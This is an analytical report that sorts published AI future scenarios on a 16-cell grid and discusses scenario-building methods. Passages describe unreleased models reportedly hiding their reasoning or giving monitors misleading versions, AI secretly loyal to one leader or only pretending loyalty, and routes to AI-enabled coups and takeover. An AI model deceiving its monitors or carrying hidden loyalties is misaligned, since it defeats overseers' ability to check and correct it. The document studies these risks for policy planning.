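- **Controllability:** Do AI systems do what their operators want, whatever the operators' motives, and can the operators stop them?

The four questions have two possible answers each, which gives 16 cells. Eleven of the works discussed so far contain 49 scenarios, counting each alternative ending as one. The count excludes Costa and Aparicio's paper, which concerns other factors, and OpenAI's four quadrants, which have no storylines. Only 23 of the 49 scenarios include answers to all four questions. Where GO-Science gives scores, 4 or 5 counts as the high end of an axis and 1 or 2 as the low end, while a 3 is placed according to the scenario's description. GO-Science's safety and security scores also cover misuse, so for controllability the description overrides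 the score. A question mark shows a doubtful placement.

| | Concentrated, controllable | Concentrated, not controllable | Dispersed, controllable | Dispersed, not controllable |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| **Fast capability, fast diffusion** | AI Disrupts the Workforce (?), Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (?), Transformation Economy, Licensed utopia, Authoritarian Advantage, AI 2027's slowdown ending | Take-Off, The cognitive revolution (?), Loss of control, AI 2027's race ending | Augmented Growth (?), Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads (?), The Wild Frontier (?), Plan A (?) | Empty |
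| **Fast capability, slow diffusion** | Empty | Empty | Empty | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
| **Slow capability, fast diffusion** | Silicon blackmail | Empty | AI "Wild West" (?), A bright winter (?), Decentralised mayhem (?), The agent economy (?) | Open Frontier (?) |
| **Slow capability, slow diffusion** | AI Disappoints, Slow Burn (?) | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Four combinations account for 18 of the 23 scenarios. Another four have one or two scenarios each, and eight have none. The scenarios vary least on diffusion, with AI spreading quickly in 20 of the 23. Only one of the 15 scenarios with fast capability growth has slow diffusion.

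Readers may disagree with 13 of the placements in particular:

| Scenario | Reason for doubt | Alternative answer |
| - | - | - |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Its systems are narrow, despite a capability score of 4 | Slow capability |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Evaluators can't tell whether the system only behaves well in tests | Not controllable |
| The cognitive revolution | The AIs' goals are what they seem, but people no longer steer events | Controllable |
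| Augmented Growth | The "several" leading companies may number five or fewer | Concentrated |
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The number of leading developers is unclear | Concentrated |
| The Wild Frontier | Many groups use AGI, but perhaps not all of them can control it | Not controllable |
| Plan A | Governments hold progress back | Slow capability |
| AI "Wild West" | Its score for use is only 3 | Slow diffusion |
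| A bright winter | AI becomes an ordinary tool, but gradually | Slow diffusion |
| Decentralised mayhem | A breakthrough ends the plateau | Fast capability |
| The agent economy | Five American firms still lead | Concentrated |
| Open Frontier | Operators lose control only occasionally | Controllable |
| Slow Burn | Its distribution score is 3 in one place and 2 in another | Dispersed |

These changes could fill two of the empty cells, the dispersed and controllable one in the row for slow capability and slow diffusion, and the dispersed and not controllable one in the row for fast capability and fast diffusion. None of them would fill the three empty cells in the row for fast capability and slow diffusion.

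The other 26 scenarios leave at least one question open:

| Work | Scenarios without a place | Questions left open |
| - | - | - |
| *Five Worlds of AI* | All five | Control, and more for AI-Fizzle |
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | All four | Diffusion, control and controllability |
| World Economic Forum | All four | Control and controllability |
| Özcan and colleagues | Unstable pause, Hot war, Multipolar world | Diffusion and controllability |
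| RAND | The New '90s, The AGI Coup, The Corked Bottle | Diffusion |
| RAND | Cold War 2 | Controllability |
| RAND | Mushroom Cloud Computing | Diffusion and controllability |
| AI Pathways (Foresight Institute) | Tool AI | Control |
| AI Pathways (Foresight Institute) | d/acc | Capability |
| Anthropic, 2023 | All three | Everything except controllability |

### Two gaps that mostly close

Across all the sets, eight scenarios combine dispersed control with controllable AI. This combination seemed to be missing from GO-Science's 2023 scenarios, where open access always came with a low safety score. All eight placements are doubtful, but for four of them the only doubt is about the speed of progress or diffusion. The eight range from Plan A, which its authors recommend, to Decentralised mayhem, in which AI obeys thousands of criminals.

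Slow progress with concentrated control is also covered better than it first appears. Three scenarios have this combination, and AI Disrupts the Workforce and The agent economy would too if their doubtful answers changed. Silicon blackmail already explores the main danger, that a few companies can put pressure on governments even if AI improves slowly. Fast progress with slow diffusion needs a new scenario more urgently than either of these combinations.

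### Powerful AI that few people use

AI could become very capable without spreading widely if its owners kept it to themselves, if governments restricted it, or if most organisations took decades to adopt it. The first two have already happened to some extent.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) describes internal debates at the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some had learned to hide their reasoning or to write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

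If these accounts are right, the most advanced AI now has a combination of features that the scenario sets leave out: fast capability growth, slow diffusion, concentrated control and poor controllability. AI 2027 briefly describes this combination, when only OpenBrain uses Agent-4, but in both of its endings AI soon spreads through government and the economy. No scenario describes what happens if the models stay inside the companies for ten years.

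The American government restricted access to new AI models earlier in the year. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took two new models offline in June, days after unveiling them, because the government had barred foreign nationals from using them. The government then allowed Anthropic to provide one of them, Mythos 5, to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 companies and institutions. OpenAI limited a new model to customers the administration had approved, but said this was temporary and expected wider availability within weeks. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the episode as a shift of power from technology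 companies to the government.

Such restrictions would give people in jobs that AI could otherwise do time to adapt. The companies and their approved customers would gain an advantage over everyone else, while foreign firms and small businesses would lose access. Outside researchers would find it harder to test the models for faults. Patients might lose less than expected, because a company can publish what a model discovers without releasing the model. Mills gives an example from mathematics, in which an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can now use the proof. A scenario writer should therefore treat access to AI and access to its results as separate questions.

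The most important policy would be to inspect AI that companies use internally. Anthropic itself told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An executive order from June set up a voluntary process for officials to examine the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before public release. That process would not cover a model that a company never releases, even if the model wrote the company's software and designed its next model.

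The restrictions may not last. Companies need revenue, and some employees fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety. The third cause, slow adoption, could last much longer, but it calls for different policies. If hospitals have access to good AI but can't use it, inspecting AI companies won't help. The government would need to pay for training and trials and decide who is liable for mistakes.

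### Obedient AI and a seizure of power

Six scenarios combine fast progress, fast diffusion, concentrated control and controllable AI, but none includes a small group using obedient AI to overthrow a democracy. In one of them, Authoritarian Advantage, an existing dictatorship becomes stronger. In another, the slowdown ending of AI 2027, a committee might keep its power permanently.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines how this could happen once AI surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking. It identifies three dangers:

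- **Open loyalty to one leader.** An army might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear instructions on what to do when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could tell its AI workers to make the next generation secretly loyal to that person. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached military systems.
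- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or take over other people's robots.

The leaders would gain, at least at first. Other citizens would lose the protection they now get from rulers' need for soldiers, officials and workers. Even the leaders' allies would be at risk, since AI could replace them too.

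Forethought argues that an AI-enabled coup is a danger whether or not researchers solve alignment. Solving it could let someone align AI with one person's wishes. If it remains unsolved, a leader might stage a coup with AI that was only pretending to be loyal, and later lose power to it. A reader of the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* adds that a plotter who has to trust AI to seize power can't easily use other people to keep it under control. On this view, the two dangers are not simple alternatives, because a coup attempt would make an AI takeover more likely.

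The evidence for the separate steps is stronger than the evidence for the whole scenario. Researchers have built AI systems that hide a goal until they can act on it, and small military units have carried out successful coups. But the report assumes capabilities far beyond those of early 2025. For the first two dangers, it also assumes that governments or armies rely heavily on AI. The risk therefore depends on how far AI spreads within a few institutions, and its spread through the rest of the economy may hardly matter.

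The recommended safeguards include checking models for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and ensuring that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. These safeguards partly conflict with the case for withholding dangerous models. Keeping a model inside one company prevents terrorists from using it but also creates the exclusive access that Forethought fears. A government could reduce the conflict by giving several independent bodies, such as auditors and a legislature's own experts, access to models that remain closed to the public.

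### Prosperity with steadily less influence

People could also lose power without a coup or a rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes such a process, summarised in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). As AI becomes better than human experts in many fields, it replaces people first in jobs and then in economic decisions. AI-generated material increasingly shapes culture. The state becomes efficient but no longer needs citizens to help run it. Eventually, institutions stop serving people's interests, and people can't reverse the change.

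The grid has no cell for a gradual loss of human influence. This could happen even if every system did what its operator wanted and thousands of firms owned the systems, so the world would look like Augmented Growth or Plan A. The nearest existing scenario is The cognitive revolution, but in it people lose their influence during a very rapid takeoff.

In a prosperous version, a public dividend replaces wages and AI keeps improving medicine and services. Consumers and owners gain, and most people may be content. But workers can no longer strike, and the government no longer depends on taxes from their wages, so politicians have less reason to listen to them. If a later government cut the dividend, people would have few ways to resist. A policy for this world would protect people's influence as well as their income, for example by giving citizens voting shares in AI companies or keeping people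 in jobs where they can refuse an order.

Direct evidence is difficult to find because the process would begin with changes that many people welcome. Officials could track how many public decisions take effect without human approval, and how often those decisions are overturned. The November dispute between company leaders about handing decisions to AI shows that the question has become practical, but not that people are already losing influence.

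Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. These accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse, such as job losses that weaken workers' political influence, but hardly any that slows it. But people interpret what is happening and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Responses would also differ between countries. The European Union's social protections might soften the loss of jobs, while the Chinese government could control both AI and public discussion of it.

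People may even react before the technology arrives. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. Similarly, if enough people believe that superintelligence is close, they might force governments to stop it, and a prediction that AI will take over could then prove false because people believed it. Jedlička calls such a sudden social change a "social singularity", to distinguish it from a sudden leap in the technology.

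This is a good reason to add branches, but a weaker reason to think that disempowerment is unlikely. The machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to suppress revolts. Jedlička also accepts that the gradual story could run for a long time before any upheaval, and doesn't provide a full procedure for building scenarios. A writer could still turn the critique into three branches, starting when a third of office workers have lost their jobs:

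1. Most people accept the dividend, and their influence continues to shrink.
2. A mass movement wins legal limits on AI in some countries, while others carry on.
3. A government uses AI to defeat the movement, which leaves people with less influence than if they had not protested.

The three branches could begin with the same AI, owned by the same companies.

### Differences among good futures

Scenario sets usually include more than one way for things to go wrong, but few compare several good outcomes. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that this comparison matters a great deal. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* separates "surviving", which means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or a permanent loss of power, from "flourishing", which means improving the future that follows if people avoid them.

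The argument uses a simple formula:

Expected value of the future = probability of survival × value of the future if people survive

*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if we survive, a future worth 10% of the best one people could achieve. The expected value is then 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%. *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* points out that raising the value of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do just as much good, since 0.8 × 12.5% is also 10%. If extinction counts as zero, the gap between the 10% future and the best one is nine times the gap between extinction and the 10% future.

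The result depends on the 10%, which nobody can measure. Someone who thinks that any free and prosperous world is nearly as good as possible would start from 90%, and survival would then matter far more. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* compares reaching a near-ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is easier if the island is large, meaning that many possible futures are near-ideal. A chapter of *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) considers value as a product of several factors. With five factors, a world half as good as possible on each would have about 3% of the maximum value, so very few futures would be near-ideal. If the factors were added instead, the same world would score 50%.

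MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to working on flourishing is that it is hard to do anything useful about it. It is clearer how to test a dangerous model than how to improve a civilisation thousands of years from now. The series therefore recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future.

This approach starts from a value judgement, but scenario writers can use it to find structural questions. For example, a writer comparing AI 2027's slowdown ending with Plan A as starting points would need to describe who can change the rules later, who owns the new wealth and which decisions nobody can undo.

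### Could the empty cells be impossible?

A cell may be empty because no such world could exist. Four questions form six pairs, each with four combinations of answers, so a morphological analysis would check 24 pairs of answers for contradictions. Each of the 24 occurs in at least one scenario on the grid, although only Open Frontier, whose placement is doubtful, combines slow capability with uncontrollable AI. If the existing scenarios are coherent, checking pairs doesn't rule out any empty cell. But three or four answers can conflict even when no two of them do, so whole cells are worth examining too.

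One empty cell combines fast capability, fast diffusion, dispersed control and AI that people can't control. The "ecosystem" scenario in Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) is very similar. In it, many AI agents depend on one another, and people depend on them as they do on the internet and power grids. Nobody can shut the network down, and its overall behaviour is hard to predict. The agents could be less capable than people, equally capable or superhuman. Individual operators might still be able to switch off their own agents, so the scenario belongs in this cell, and shows that the cell is coherent, only if doing so would cut off services that people can't live without.

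The combination of fast capability gains, slow diffusion, dispersed control and controllable AI is harder to defend. If many suppliers sold powerful and obedient AI, most firms would have a strong reason to buy it. Takahashi expects highly autonomous AI to spread to nearly every field soon after its invention because it would be so profitable. Something else would therefore have to slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor describe several obstacles that could do so, including the consequences of mistakes, unwritten knowledge and the need to reorganise work, which delayed the gains from electricity. The combination is coherent as long as such obstacles last, so anyone writing such a scenario needs to name them and say when they would end.

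### Choosing five scenarios

Planners can't use 16 scenarios, and Wack would have stopped at four. With four two-ended questions, however, five scenarios are enough to include all 24 pairs of answers. One such selection is:

| Capability | Diffusion | Control | Controllable? | Scenario |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Slow | Slow | Concentrated | Yes | Slow Burn |
| Slow | Fast | Dispersed | No | Open Frontier |
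| Fast | Fast | Concentrated | Yes | Transformation Economy |
| Fast | Slow | Concentrated | No | New: companies use powerful models internally but can't reliably control them |
| Fast | Slow | Dispersed | Yes | New: many suppliers sell reliable AI, but most organisations adopt it slowly |

As placed here, GO-Science's own five scenarios from 2026 include 21 of the 24 pairs, and the three missing pairs all involve slow diffusion. The selection above adds them by replacing Augmented Growth and Take-Off with two new scenarios. A government that wanted to prepare for catastrophe should keep Take-Off as a sixth scenario, because a set can cover every pair and still omit the most dangerous world.

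Each cell also needs a believable story that leads to it. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) automates the search for these stories. An analyst lists the actors, their goals, the possible events and the conditions each event requires. The analyst also chooses the "drivers", the facts that distinguish one future from another. The program searches for chains of events up to a set length and keeps one story for each combination of drivers it can reach. It rejects stories that contradict themselves, contain events without a cause or purpose, or leave everything the organisation cares about unchanged.

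One test started from January 2021 and used as its drivers whether each pair among six countries was at war. Fifteen pairs allow 32,768 combinations, but the program could reach only eight within five events. These included each of the three wars that broke out between those countries by January 2026. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because the researchers built the test after the wars had started, and they present it as an illustration. The program also can't include an event that the analyst didn't list. For AI, the list might include a company withholding a model, a rival releasing an open one and a government restricting access.

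*Polyscene* defines a challenging scenario as one whose outcome on at least one driver differs from what the organisation expects. By this definition, a favourable world can challenge officials who expect trouble. GO-Science, however, made its 2023 set challenging by leaving out largely favourable worlds.

Planners may also need to ask further questions within a cell. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) divides AI crises into four classes and chooses three two-ended axes for each, which gives eight scenarios per class. The paper fixes the axes in advance because a careless choice of scenarios can distort a whole plan. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios that the American government once used to plan for emergencies concerned terrorism. For biological threats, the axes are how concentrated access to the AI is, whether anyone intends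 the outcome, and whether the actor has the authority to use AI for that purpose. For the concentration of power, the paper keeps the axes for intent and authority but replaces the one for access with whether AI acts without human approval.

The grid of 16 cells leaves out intent and legitimacy, so worlds that differ in either can fall in the same cell. A coup is intended and illegitimate. If a president replaces officials with loyal AI and the courts allow it, the outcome is intended but legitimate. Gradual disempowerment can be unintended and legitimate at every step. A planner could therefore write two versions of the Transformation Economy scenario, one in which the two leading companies obey the law and one in which their executives use AI to seize power.

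Mengesha and colleagues then rate how useful different government powers would be in each scenario. So far they have rated only 13 of 65, each at most twice, so the results are provisional. The ability to coordinate institutions ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried, which suggests that a government could start with coordination before agreeing on which future is most likely. Every scenario fits at least two of GO-Science's 2026 worlds, but far more fit Take-Off than Slow Burn, perhaps partly because the researchers preferred more severe scenarios when several fitted the same combination. That preference suits crisis planning, but a set meant to explore the future more widely would need a different rule.
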